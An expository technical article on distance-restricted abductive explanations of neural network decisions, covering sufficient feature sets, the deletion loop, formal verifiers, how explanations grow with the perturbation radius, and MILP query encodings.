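# Distance-restricted abductive explanations of neural network decisions

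## What does an abductive explanation of a prediction promise?

An abductive explanation of a machine-learning classifier's decision names a set of input features that are enough to determine it. It guarantees mathematically that the classifier will return the same answer as long as those features keep their current values, however the other features change. Establishing this guarantee requires a proof from the model itself. A distance-restricted abductive explanation gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only if the other features change by no more than a small amount chosen in advance. Researchers turned to the weaker version mainly for neural networks, where the stronger one takes a lot of computation and can include every input feature.

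The demand for explanations often comes from people affected by a decision, such as the rejection of a loan, job or visa application. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) notes that they may even have a legal right to an explanation. The best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, try the model on a sample of inputs and give each feature an importance score. Biradar, Izza and colleagues object in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) that such scores rest on a small fraction of the possible inputs and are easy to manipulate. Abductive explanations belong to a rival approach, logic-based or formal explainability, which Marques-Silva dates to 2018 and 2019 in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024).

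### Sufficient sets

A classifier is a function κ that assigns each input to one of a finite list of classes. An input is a list of m features, x = (x₁, …, xₘ). A feature might be an applicant's age, the brightness of a pixel or a word in a review. Each feature has its own range of possible values, and the input domain D is the set of all combinations of these values. Below, v is the input being explained and c = κ(v) is its prediction.

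Biradar and colleagues give a small example in which a made-up rule grants a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants the money for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old who wants to study, has a credit score of 750 and has 60,000 in the bank gets the loan. With the credit score fixed at 750, the applicant would still get it whatever their age, purpose and bank balance. The credit score alone is therefore a *sufficient set*, meaning that fixing it guarantees the same prediction for every allowed change to the other features. The bank balance alone is another, and age together with purpose is a third. Age alone is not sufficient, because a 30-year-old who wants a car and has a credit score of 500 and an empty account would not get the loan. That applicant is a *counterexample*, a concrete allowed input on which the prediction differs.

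The features in the set are the *fixed features* and all the others are the *free features*. A free feature may still matter to the decision. An applicant who is told only "age and purpose" learns that those two were enough. Biradar and colleagues point out that the applicant cannot conclude from this that the credit score played no part. In this example, the credit score would have secured the loan by itself.

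### The two definitions

In the original, unrestricted version, a set S of features is sufficient if

∀x ∈ D: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S) ⇒ κ(x) = c

The formula means that every input x in the domain that agrees with v on all the fixed features has class c. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) states this in terms of people: any individual who shares these features gets the same decision. The formula doesn't cover inputs that differ from v on a fixed feature, which may or may not get class c.

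The distance-restricted version adds one condition:

∀x ∈ D: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S, and ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε) ⇒ κ(x) = c

The guarantee covers only inputs x whose distance from v is at most ε. These inputs form the *perturbation ball* around v, and ε is its *radius*.

The subscript p specifies which *norm* is used to measure distance. For a move from (1, 1, 1) to (1.5, 1, 0.5), the maximum norm gives the largest single change, 0.5. The sum norm adds the sizes of the changes and gives 1, and the Euclidean norm, or straight-line distance, gives about 0.71. A fourth measure counts the features that changed, here 2. The choice affects what the guarantee covers. Under the maximum norm the ball is a box, and every free feature can move by the full ε regardless of the others, whereas under the sum norm the changes to the free features can total at most ε. With the counting measure and ε = m, the extra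 condition excludes nothing. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, use this to show that the unrestricted definition is a special case of the restricted one.

Their paper also gives a three-feature example in which the two definitions lead to different explanations. The features are real numbers, and the class is 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1), which is in class 1. If free features may take any value, all three features must be fixed, since a large enough x₂ or x₃ breaks the inequality and x₁ = 0 breaks the first condition. Under the sum norm with ε = 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because the class then changes only if x₂ + x₃ exceeds 4, and the sum can reach only 3 within that distance.

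The restricted definition also connects explanations to older research on the robustness of neural networks. An *adversarial example* is an input inside the ball whose class differs from that of v, and robustness research aims to find such inputs or prove that none exist. A set S is sufficient within the ball exactly when no adversarial example agrees with v on every feature in S. A tool built to check robustness can therefore also check explanations, provided it lets the user fix some features.

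### Subset-minimal and smallest

The full feature set is always sufficient under both formulas, but it explains nothing. When every feature is fixed, the only input that agrees with v is v itself, which has class c.

An abductive explanation therefore has to be *subset-minimal*, meaning that it is a sufficient set and removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. (Much of the literature calls a sufficient set without this property a "weak" abductive explanation.) In the loan case, credit score plus age is sufficient but not an explanation, since age is superfluous. Age plus purpose is an explanation, because the rule can refuse the loan once either feature is free to vary. A sufficient set is *smallest* if no other has fewer features. Credit score alone and bank balance alone are both smallest, but age plus purpose is not.

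Finding a subset-minimal set takes one question about the network per feature, but finding the smallest set is much harder. For general neural networks, finding the smallest set is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP. In practice, this means an exponential number of questions in the worst case, each NP-hard (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*).

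A subset-minimal explanation can be larger than the smallest possible one. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, compared the two kinds on small networks trained on twelve tabular data sets, with 9 to 32 features each and half an hour of computing per data set. The search for subset-minimal explanations finished on all twelve and the search for smallest ones on nine. Averaged over those nine, a subset-minimal explanation contained about 58% of the features and a smallest one about 53%, which is a modest difference. But these were unrestricted explanations of networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. On images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels, the search for a smallest explanation never finished within an hour, so the two kinds could not be compared. The gap can be wider for other networks. Refaeli and colleagues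 worked with networks of a special additive form, in which a stricter notion of sufficiency makes an exact search feasible, and got significantly smaller explanations than the usual feature-by-feature method produces.

### What a verifier does

Real-valued features allow infinitely many inputs, so sampling cannot prove that a set of features is sufficient. Proving it requires a *verifier*, a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and either proves that the property holds for every input in the region or returns a counterexample. Here the region contains every input in which the fixed features keep their values and the free features take any allowed values, and the property is that the network predicts class c.

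In practice, there is a third outcome: the program gives up or runs out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the field's annual competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives none for a timeout or "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Many fast verifiers are sound but not complete. They replace the network with a simpler, conservative approximation, so a proof for the approximation also holds for the network, but a failed proof doesn't show that the property is false. *FAME* (2026) justifies this tradeoff on the grounds that exact methods quickly become intractable for realistic networks. Huang and Marques-Silva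 use the same two words differently, applying them to a tool that *finds adversarial examples*. They call such a tool complete if it never misses an adversarial example. It therefore never wrongly reports that there are none, which is what the other work discussed here calls soundness.

Soundness is also limited because the proof covers the network as a mathematical function on real numbers, while actual hardware rounds. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated left to right, but 1 if the subtraction is done first. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results. They designed these networks to be malicious, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks deviate far from their proofs.

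### The deletion loop

The basic algorithm for computing an abductive explanation starts with the useless explanation that fixes every feature, then tries to free each feature once, in order. After freeing a feature, it uses a verifier to check whether the prediction still holds for every allowed input. If the verifier proves that it does, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again. On the three-feature example, the algorithm runs as follows.

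| Feature to free | Any value allowed | Sum norm, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | counterexample (0, 1, 1), fix again | counterexample (0, 1, 1), fix again |
| x₂ | counterexample (1, 10, 1), fix again | proved, leave free |
| x₃ | counterexample (1, 1, 10), fix again | proved, leave free |
| Explanation | {x₁, x₂, x₃} | {x₁} |

In the last query of the right-hand column, x₂ and x₃ are free together because the loop tests each feature with all previously freed features still free.

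The loop needs only one pass, with exactly one check per feature, because a feature it kept early on can't become superfluous after later changes. With or without a ball, a sufficient set of features stays sufficient when another is added, because fixing more features only shrinks the set of inputs to check. Suppose the loop kept feature j because of some counterexample. That counterexample differs from v only in j and in features that were already free, and those stay free to the end. Freeing j at the end would therefore still allow this input, which has the wrong class.

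An image still requires many questions. In *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the loop on a small digit-recognition network. Each of the 784 questions took about 0.28 seconds, and a whole explanation took a little under four minutes. On a convolutional network for the same digits, the loop reached their four-hour limit every time.

The explanation the loop returns depends on the order in which it goes through the features. For the loan applicant, if the order is age, purpose, credit score, bank balance, the loop frees the first three and returns the bank balance. In the reverse order, it returns age and purpose. Both explanations are subset-minimal, though the second has twice as many features.

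The final set is sufficient because the verifier is sound, and it is subset-minimal because the verifier is also complete. If the verifier can't decide whether a feature can be freed, the loop has to keep that feature fixed to be safe, even if it is unnecessary.

### Where the definitions come from

In logic, abduction means reasoning back from an observation to hypotheses that would entail it. Ignatiev and colleagues applied this to neural networks in a 2019 AAAI paper. They wrote the network as constraints, which served as the background theory, and treated the feature values as the hypotheses and the prediction as the observation. Shih, Choi and Darwiche had defined an equivalent notion for Bayesian network classifiers in 2018, called prime implicant explanations. In both cases, the free features could take any value.

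La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) introduced the first bounded version, for text, in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*. They argued that with unbounded changes most explanations of a language classifier would consist of the entire input, so they let the free words vary only within a limited region. They called the result an optimal robust explanation, where "optimal" means a sufficient set of least total cost. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) applied the idea to images in *VERIX* and kept the name, but their "optimal" means only subset-minimal.

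Huang and Marques-Silva then stated the general definition in 2023, for any norm and any classifier, and worked out how it relates to the unrestricted one. They wanted to explain larger networks. Exact unrestricted methods could handle about 20 ReLU units (the standard artificial neuron). Using an off-the-shelf robustness tool, they explained aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units, though these networks had only five input features.

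The restricted definition has since become common enough in work on neural networks that some papers give no other. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and Refaeli and colleagues both define a "sufficient explanation" directly on a ball of radius ε, so the phrase can now mean two different guarantees, depending on the paper.

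## What happens to the explanation as the allowed distance grows?

As the radius ε grows, the perturbation ball contains more inputs, and some of the new ones may belong to another class. More features may then have to stay fixed to rule those inputs out. The smallest explanation of a prediction therefore stays the same size or grows. Programs usually compute a subset-minimal explanation instead, which sometimes shrinks when the ball grows.

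### The three-feature classifier at every radius

The three-feature classifier of Huang and Marques-Silva shows both effects. It assigns class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1). With the sum norm and ε = 1, fixing x₁ is enough, while the unrestricted definition requires fixing all three features. With the maximum norm, the explanation goes through more stages between these two as ε grows.

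At (1, 1, 1), 4x₁ is 4 and x₂ + x₃ is 2, which leaves a margin of 2. The worst that can happen is that x₁ falls by ε and the other two rise by ε. Freeing x₁ therefore costs up to 4ε of the margin, and freeing x₂ or x₃ costs up to ε each. A set of fixed features is sufficient as long as the free ones together cost no more than 2. (The other condition, 0 < x₁ < 2, can fail only if x₁ is free and ε is at least 1. By then x₁ has long since used up the margin.)

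| Fixed features | Largest cost of the free features | Sufficient up to ε = |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6ε | 1/3 |
| {x₂} or {x₃} | 5ε | 0.4 |
| {x₂, x₃} | 4ε | 0.5 |
| {x₁} | 2ε | 1 |
| {x₁, x₂} or {x₁, x₃} | ε | 2 |
| {x₁, x₂, x₃} | 0 | no limit |

Each set is therefore sufficient up to its own radius. For each range of ε, the next table lists only the subset-minimal sets, along with the one that the deletion loop returns if it tries to free x₁, x₂ and x₃ in that order.

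| ε | All abductive explanations | Returned by the deletion loop |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | the empty set | the empty set |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} | {x₃} |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} | {x₂, x₃} |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | {x₁} | {x₁} |
| above 1, up to 2 | {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} | {x₁, x₃} |
| above 2 | {x₁, x₂, x₃} | {x₁, x₂, x₃} |

In the smallest balls, every input has class 1, so no feature needs to stay fixed and the explanation is empty. Huang and Marques-Silva describe such cases as having no explanation, but by their definition the empty set counts as an explanation. In balls with a radius above 2, the only explanation is the unrestricted one.

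That end point depends on the range of values each feature may take. Here the features can be any real number. If each could only lie between 0 and 2, a ball of radius 1 would cover the whole domain, and x₂ + x₃ could never exceed 4. The unrestricted explanation would then be {x₁} alone. An unrestricted explanation that includes every feature may therefore result as much from the choice of a wide domain as from the classifier.

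The explanation also depends on the norm. Under the sum norm, the worst input changes only the free feature with the largest effect, by the full ε. The explanation for this classifier then has only three stages: the empty set up to ε = 0.5, {x₁} up to ε = 2, and all three features beyond that.

### What carries over from one radius to another

Izza and colleagues prove that a set sufficient at one radius is also sufficient at every smaller radius, because any counterexample inside the smaller ball would also lie inside the larger one, which contains none. This holds for any classifier and any norm.

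The size of the smallest explanation therefore never decreases as ε grows. If the smallest explanation at ε = 1 has five features, those five are also sufficient at ε = 0.5, so the smallest explanation there has at most five. In the example, the smallest explanations for the six ranges have 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 features.

However, an explanation that is minimal at one distance may not be minimal at a smaller or larger one. For example, {x₁, x₂} is a minimal explanation at ε = 1.5. It is still sufficient at ε = 0.8, but x₂ is no longer needed. Similarly, {x₂, x₃} is a minimal explanation at ε = 0.45 but isn't even sufficient at ε = 0.6.

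Nor does a larger explanation have to contain the smaller one that it replaces. Izza and colleagues construct a case, again with three features, the input (1, 1, 1) and the sum norm, in which only four points belong to the other class:

- (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0.5), both at distance 1
- (−0.5, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −0.5), both at distance 1.5

At ε = 1, only the first two points are within reach. Both require a change to x₂, so fixing x₂ is enough. At ε = 1.5, changing x₁ alone or x₃ alone can alter the class, so both must stay fixed. Once they are fixed, changing x₂ can't alter the class. The smallest explanation therefore changes from {x₂} to {x₁, x₃}, and the two sets share no features. A feature that is enough to explain the decision for small changes may not be part of the explanation for larger ones.

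Huang and Marques-Silva also write that the number of explanations never falls as the distance grows. Their classifier contradicts this under the maximum norm, since it has 1, 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1 explanations over the six ranges. Their proposition holds instead for the number of feature sets whose change can alter the prediction. In this classifier, that number rises from 0 to 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 of the eight possible sets, while the number of sufficient sets falls from 8 to 1.

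### Why a computed explanation can shrink

The explanation in the last column of the second table changes from {x₂, x₃} to {x₁} as ε passes 0.5, so the loop returns a smaller explanation for a larger ball.

At ε = 0.45, the loop first tries to free x₁. This can reduce the margin of 2 by at most 1.8, so the verifier confirms the prediction and x₁ stays free. In the worst case only 0.2 of the margin remains, and freeing either x₂ or x₃ as well could reduce it by another 0.45. The verifier returns the counterexample (0.55, 1.45, 1) for x₂ and (0.55, 1, 1.45) for x₃, so the loop keeps both fixed and ends with the explanation {x₂, x₃}.

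At ε = 0.6, freeing x₁ could reduce the margin by 2.4. The verifier returns a counterexample such as (0.4, 1, 1), and the loop fixes x₁ again. This leaves the whole margin for x₂ and x₃. Freeing both can reduce it by at most 1.2, so both stay free and the loop ends with {x₁}.

In the smaller ball, the loop freed x₁ because it came first, and this used up almost the whole margin. In the larger ball, the loop couldn't free x₁. With the order reversed, it returns {x₁} at both radii.

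Because {x₁} is sufficient at 0.6, it is also sufficient at 0.45, without further proof. If the loop returns a smaller set at the larger of two radii, you can also use that set at the smaller radius, which means the explanation the loop found there was not the smallest one.

For neural additive models, the right order for freeing features is known. These models add up the outputs of separate small networks, one per feature, so at a given radius, freeing a feature can move the output toward a different decision by at most a fixed amount, as in the example. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) proves that freeing the features in increasing order of this amount gives a smallest explanation, with one check per feature once the order is known.

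In an ordinary network, how much freeing one feature can change the output depends on which others are already free, so no feature has a fixed effect. Instead, the loop usually starts with the features to which the output is least sensitive. This often gives smaller explanations but doesn't guarantee the smallest, so the loop can still return a smaller explanation for a larger ball.

### The same growth seen from the other side

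A *contrastive set* is a minimal set of features that can alter the prediction when changed within the allowed region. An abductive explanation, by contrast, is a set of features whose values are enough to keep the class.

Abductive explanations and contrastive sets determine each other. A set of features is an abductive explanation exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive set and no smaller part of it does (a minimal hitting set). If an explanation missed a contrastive set, all the features in that set would be free, and changing them could alter the class. Conversely, if at least one feature from each contrastive set is fixed, no contrastive set is entirely free, so no allowed change alters the class. Likewise, the contrastive sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations.

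At ε = 0.45 the contrastive sets in the example are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}:

- Changing x₁ alone is not enough, because 4 × 0.55 is 2.2 and x₂ + x₃ is only 2.
- Changing x₂ and x₃ is not enough either, because their sum reaches only 2.9 and 4x₁ is 4.
- Changing x₁ together with x₂ is enough, because the sum rises to 2.45 and 4x₁ falls to 2.2. The same goes for x₁ with x₃.

One can include a feature from each set by taking x₁, which is in both, or by taking x₂ from one and x₃ from the other. These choices give the two explanations in the table, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}.

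Explanations grow because smaller contrastive sets replace larger ones as the radius increases. Just above ε = 1/3, the class changes only if all three features move, so fixing any one of them prevents the change. Above 0.5, x₁ can change the class by itself. Above 2, every feature can, so every feature must stay fixed. In general, a set of features that can change the class at one radius can still do so at any larger radius, though a subset may be enough.

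The relation is older than the distance-restricted definition. In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved a version with no distance bound and no particular input in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. They define an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a class, and a counterexample as a minimal set that rules the class out. They show that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Their running example is predicting whether a restaurant customer will wait for a table. One explanation for waiting is that the restaurant has some patrons and the estimated wait is not over an hour. This contradicts the counterexample in which the estimated wait is over an hour. They trace the idea to Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

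Huang and Marques-Silva extended the relation to the ball, where it holds separately at each radius. The relation lets existing algorithms list all the explanations of a prediction instead of one. Each counterexample from a verifier helps, because the features it changes must include a contrastive set. For instance, the point (0.55, 1.45, 1) gives the set {x₁, x₂}. A full list would also protect against an unlucky order in the deletion loop, but the number of explanations and the time each takes limit how many can be listed.

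### How fast explanations grow in practice

The theorem gives only the direction in which size changes, and only for the smallest explanation. Measuring how much the size changes requires experiments that explain the same network's decisions on the same inputs at different radii.

Huang and Marques-Silva tested this on their aircraft collision-avoidance networks. They ran the deletion loop at ε = 0.05 and at ε = 0.1 on three random inputs for each of 45 networks. Over the 135 inputs, the mean explanation size rose from 1.20 to 1.81 of the five features. The explanation grew for 71 inputs, stayed the same size for 56 and shrank for 8.

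The time limit may account for some of this growth. When the verifier gave no answer within 80 minutes, the loop kept the feature fixed, which can make the explanation larger than necessary. Timeouts occurred for 29 inputs at the larger radius and 6 at the smaller one. But on the 105 inputs without a timeout at either radius, the mean explanation size still rose from 1.36 to 1.86.

One of the eight cases of shrinkage can't be right, probably because of an error in the table. The table gives a two-feature explanation at 0.05 and an empty one at 0.1. But if no input in the larger ball changes the class, none in the smaller ball does either, so the explanation at 0.05 should also be empty. The other seven cases are what we would expect from the three-feature example, and none of them involved a timeout. In the most striking one, the loop returned four features at 0.05 and two at 0.1. Those two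 must also be sufficient at 0.05, so the four-feature explanation was at least twice as large as it needed to be.

The explanation was also empty more often at the smaller radius, for 63 of the 135 inputs at ε = 0.05 compared with 30 at ε = 0.1. An empty explanation is a proof of robustness, which may be useful, but it doesn't single out any feature.

Refaeli and colleagues varied the allowed distance ε for a network trained on the Adult data set, which has 14 features. Explanations generally got larger as ε grew. Most inputs remained easy to explain, but a few hard ones took longer and longer. For text, La Malfa and colleagues also found that explanations grew with the radius.

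The size of a distance-restricted explanation therefore means little without the radius. Izza and colleagues report a mean of 177 pixels for one digit network and 231 for another, but they used ε = 0.025 for the first and 0.08 for the second, so the difference can't be attributed to the networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* used 0.01 for digits but only 0.001 for the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, because the photograph network was not very robust. Izza and colleagues also remark that unrestricted explanations often contain as much as 65–75% of the features, while restricted ones can contain as little as 15%. These figures give a sense of the range, but they don't come from the same networks and inputs.

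### A small ball against the full range

Refaeli and colleagues directly compared a small ball with the full range of values on the Heart Disease data, which describe 303 patients by 13 features. They explained the predictions for the 61 patients in the test set, first letting the free features vary within ε = 0.1 under the maximum norm. Because they standardised the continuous features, 0.1 corresponds to a tenth of a standard deviation. They then repeated the experiment, letting each continuous feature take any value between its minimum and maximum in the training data.

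They ran three methods: their own, the deletion loop in a fixed order, and the deletion loop starting with the least sensitive features. Explanation sizes are percentages of the 13 features.

| Method | Measure | ε = 0.1 | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refaeli and colleagues' own | mean size | 29.1% | 61.2% |
| | mean time | 130.5 s | 303.0 s |
| | patients solved | 61 of 61 | 60 of 61 |
| Deletion loop, fixed order | mean size | 27.1% | 53.5% |
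| | mean time | 2,765.5 s | 2,820.5 s |
| | patients solved | 48 of 61 | 51 of 61 |
| Deletion loop, least sensitive first | mean size | 34.2% | 53.5% |
| | mean time | 3,369.3 s | 3,196.4 s |
| | patients solved | 11 of 61 | 13 of 61 |

Removing the distance restriction roughly doubled the number of features in the average explanation. The average rose from just under four to about eight with their own method, and from three and a half to seven with the loop in a fixed order.

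The figures for the deletion loop are less reliable. It ran out of time for 13 patients in the small ball and for 10 in the full range. Leaving these runs out would bias the averages towards easier patients, and the two averages would cover different groups. Counting them would include features that the loop never tested. The version that starts with the least sensitive features solved so few cases that its averages are weak evidence.

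Refaeli and colleagues' own method solved nearly every case, but it tests a stricter condition than ordinary sufficiency. Their network adds up small components, one for each feature and one for each pair of features, so a feature appears in several components. The method picks the worst value of a free feature separately for each component, even when no single value is the worst for all of them. In their illustration, two components share the feature x₂. They contribute −2 and 3 when x₂ = 0, and 3 and −2 when x₂ = 1. The total is 1 either way, so x₂ can safely be free. But the stricter test adds the two worst contributions, gets −4 and keeps x₂ fixed.

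Every set that passes the stricter test is sufficient in the ordinary sense, so the method's explanations are valid, but they can be larger than necessary. The excess seems to grow with the allowed distance. The method's average was 2 percentage points above the fixed-order loop's in the small ball and nearly 8 points above it in the full range. Part of the increase from 29.1% to 61.2% may therefore come from the stricter test.

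Neither method determines how fast the smallest ordinary explanation grows, because both can return sets that are larger than necessary. Refaeli and colleagues searched exhaustively for the smallest explanations at ε = 0.1, but the search finished for only 14 of the 61 patients. Those 14 explanations had about two features on average. They are unlikely to be typical, because the search tries small sets first and so finishes soonest when a small set is sufficient.

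The comparison also widens the range of only 5 of the 13 features. The other eight are categorical, such as the type of chest pain. Refaeli and colleagues code the categories as numbers, and if these were whole numbers subject to the ball, a feature could not reach another category within a distance of 0.1. It would then be stuck at its current value, and no minimal explanation would ever include it. Yet in their worked example at ε = 0.1, the explanation consists of five categorical features:

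- chest-pain type
- resting ECG result
- exercise-induced angina
- slope of the ST segment
- thalassemia status

The categorical features must therefore have been free to change category even in the small ball. The experiment tightly limits the other five features in one run but not the other, while the eight categorical features are unlimited in both. If the small ball also fixed the categorical features, the smallest explanations at ε = 0.1 could only shrink or stay the same size. The difference in size between restricted and unrestricted explanations on these data may therefore be larger than the doubling in the table. Results from one data set with 61 test patients can't show whether the same factor would hold elsewhere.

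## How does the restriction change the question put to the verifier?

At each step of the deletion loop, the verifier must either find an allowed input on which the prediction differs or prove that there is none. Under the maximum norm, the distance restriction changes only how far each free feature may move in this search. Because neurons behave more simply over a narrower range of inputs, the restriction can let the verifier answer in seconds when it would otherwise run for hours without an answer.

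### Writing out a query

The verifier takes constraints that describe an input with the same fixed features but a different class, and looks for values that satisfy all of them. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the set of fixed features is sufficient.

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, build the list from the network, the feature domains and the negated class. Once the fixed features are added, an unrestricted query has four parts:

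- The network: each hidden neuron outputs max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and the last layer gives each class k a score oₖ.
- The fixed features: xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S.
- The free features: lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i not in S, where lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the feature's domain.
- The negated conclusion: oₖ ≥ o꜀ for at least one rival class k.

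The distance-restricted query under the maximum norm has the same first, second and fourth parts. The third becomes

max(lᵢ, vᵢ − ε) ≤ xᵢ ≤ min(uᵢ, vᵢ + ε)

This is the interval from vᵢ − ε to vᵢ + ε, cut off where it would leave the domain.

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses a network small enough to write out in full. The network takes two features, x₁ from 0 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.5, and puts the input (0.7, 0.2) in class 1. Suppose the loop must check whether it can free x₁ while x₂ stays fixed.

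| Part of the query | Unrestricted | Maximum norm, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) | the same |
| Scores | o₁ = h₁ + h₂, o₂ = h₁ − h₂ | the same |
| Fixed feature | x₂ = 0.2 | the same |
| Free feature | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.7 | 0.6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.7 |
| Negated conclusion | o₂ ≥ o₁ | the same |

The unrestricted query has a solution at x₁ = 0.1, where h₁ is 0.3 and h₂ is 0, so both classes score 0.3. The loop therefore has to keep x₁ fixed. The restricted query has no solution, because when x₁ is at least 0.6, h₂ is at least 0.4 and class 1 leads by twice h₂.

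This counterexample is a tie. Gomes and colleagues require the predicted class to score strictly higher than every other class, so a tie counts as a change of prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, break ties by a fixed order of the classes. If ties went to class 1, this network would never predict anything else, and no feature would have to stay fixed in either version. Real networks rarely produce exact ties, but two tools can disagree on a borderline case just because they treat ties differently.

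With more than two classes, the negated conclusion joins several alternatives with "or": class 2 scores at least as high as the predicted class, or class 3 does, and so on. Solvers for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which handle linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers, can't take an "or" directly. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) therefore adds a variable with value 0 or 1 for each rival class. An alternative is to run a separate query for each rival. Both methods work equally well with or without the distance restriction.

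### Norms other than the maximum norm

Under the sum norm the free features share one budget, so separate intervals are not enough. The query needs an extra variable tᵢ for each free feature, with

tᵢ ≥ xᵢ − vᵢ, tᵢ ≥ vᵢ − xᵢ, and the sum of all tᵢ at most ε

The first two constraints make tᵢ at least as large as the change in the feature. All three are linear, so a MILP solver can still process them.

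The Euclidean norm requires the squared changes to add up to at most ε². A solver limited to linear constraints can only approximate this curved constraint. If distance is the number of changed features, the query needs a 0-or-1 variable for each free feature to record whether it has changed, and a limit on the sum of these variables.

Many verifiers are built around boxes. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), for example, takes the maximum-norm ball as its standard problem and mentions other norms as a possible extension. A box verifier can still help with the sum and Euclidean norms, because the box of radius ε contains both of the other balls, so a proof for the box also holds for them. But a counterexample from the box may lie outside those balls. In the three-feature classifier explained at (1, 1, 1), fixing x₁ is sufficient under the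 sum norm at ε = 1.5. The box of the same radius contains (1, 2.5, 2.5), where x₂ + x₃ is 5 and the class changes, but this point is at sum-norm distance 3. A loop that accepted it as a counterexample would fix a feature unnecessarily.

### Why narrower intervals help

The ReLU function, max(0, a), is the hard part of a query. When a is positive, the neuron is active and outputs a unchanged, and when a is negative, it is inactive and outputs 0. Each case is linear, but a solver has to consider both unless one can be ruled out.

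In this example, a neuron computes a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5), where both features are between 0 and 1. The input to be explained is (0.8, 0.3), which gives a = 1. The table gives the range of a for different choices of free features.

| Free features | How far they may move | Range of a | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | ε = 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | always active |
| x₁ and x₂ | ε = 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 | undecided |
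| x₁ and x₂ | whole domain | −0.5 to 1.5 | undecided |
| x₁ only | whole domain | 0.2 to 1.2 | always active |
| x₂ only | whole domain | 0.3 to 1.3 | always active |

In the small ball, the solver can replace the neuron with the linear expression x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. It needs two cases over the whole domain when both features are free. The second case becomes necessary once ε exceeds 0.5, because a can then fall below 0.

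Verification researchers call a neuron *stable* if it stays in one mode throughout the region, and *unstable* if its mode can change within it. A ball of radius 0 contains a single input, so every neuron is stable. As the ball grows, the number of unstable neurons rises, and *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) reports that in large networks it rises quickly.

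In the last two rows of the table, fixing one feature narrows the range of a, just as a ball does, even when the other feature may take any value. Most features are still fixed early in the deletion loop, so most neurons may be stable with or without the ball. The ball makes the most difference later, when the loop has freed more features and the queries tend to be harder.

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so U of them give up to 2ᵁ. Once a solver has fixed the mode of every neuron, the rest of the query is linear and easy. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that, in the worst case, any exact verifier that distinguishes the modes has to work through on the order of 2ᵁ cases. A network with 300 ReLUs, all unstable, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of modes. If a smaller ball left only 20 of them unstable, about a million combinations would remain.

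Solvers avoid most of these combinations by ruling out many at a time, and tight bounds help with that too. In one common MILP encoding, a variable z records the mode of the neuron, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. For the example neuron over the whole domain, the constraints on its output y are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ 1.5z, y ≤ a + 0.5(1 − z)

The numbers 1.5 and 0.5 come from the range of a. The constraints force y = a when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. Before splitting into these cases, the solver lets z take any value between 0 and 1 and checks whether this looser problem has a solution. If it has no solution, neither does the original, so the solver doesn't need to split.

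The looser problem permits some outputs that the neuron can't produce. At a = 0 the true output is 0, but with z = 0.25 the constraints above allow y to be as high as 0.375. At ε = 0.6 the lower end of the range is −0.2, so 0.2 replaces 0.5 in the last constraint, and the highest permitted value falls to about 0.18. The neuron is still unstable, but the approximation error at that point is less than half as large. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) attributes substantial speed-ups to the combination of fewer 0-or-1 variables and smaller coefficients for those that remain.

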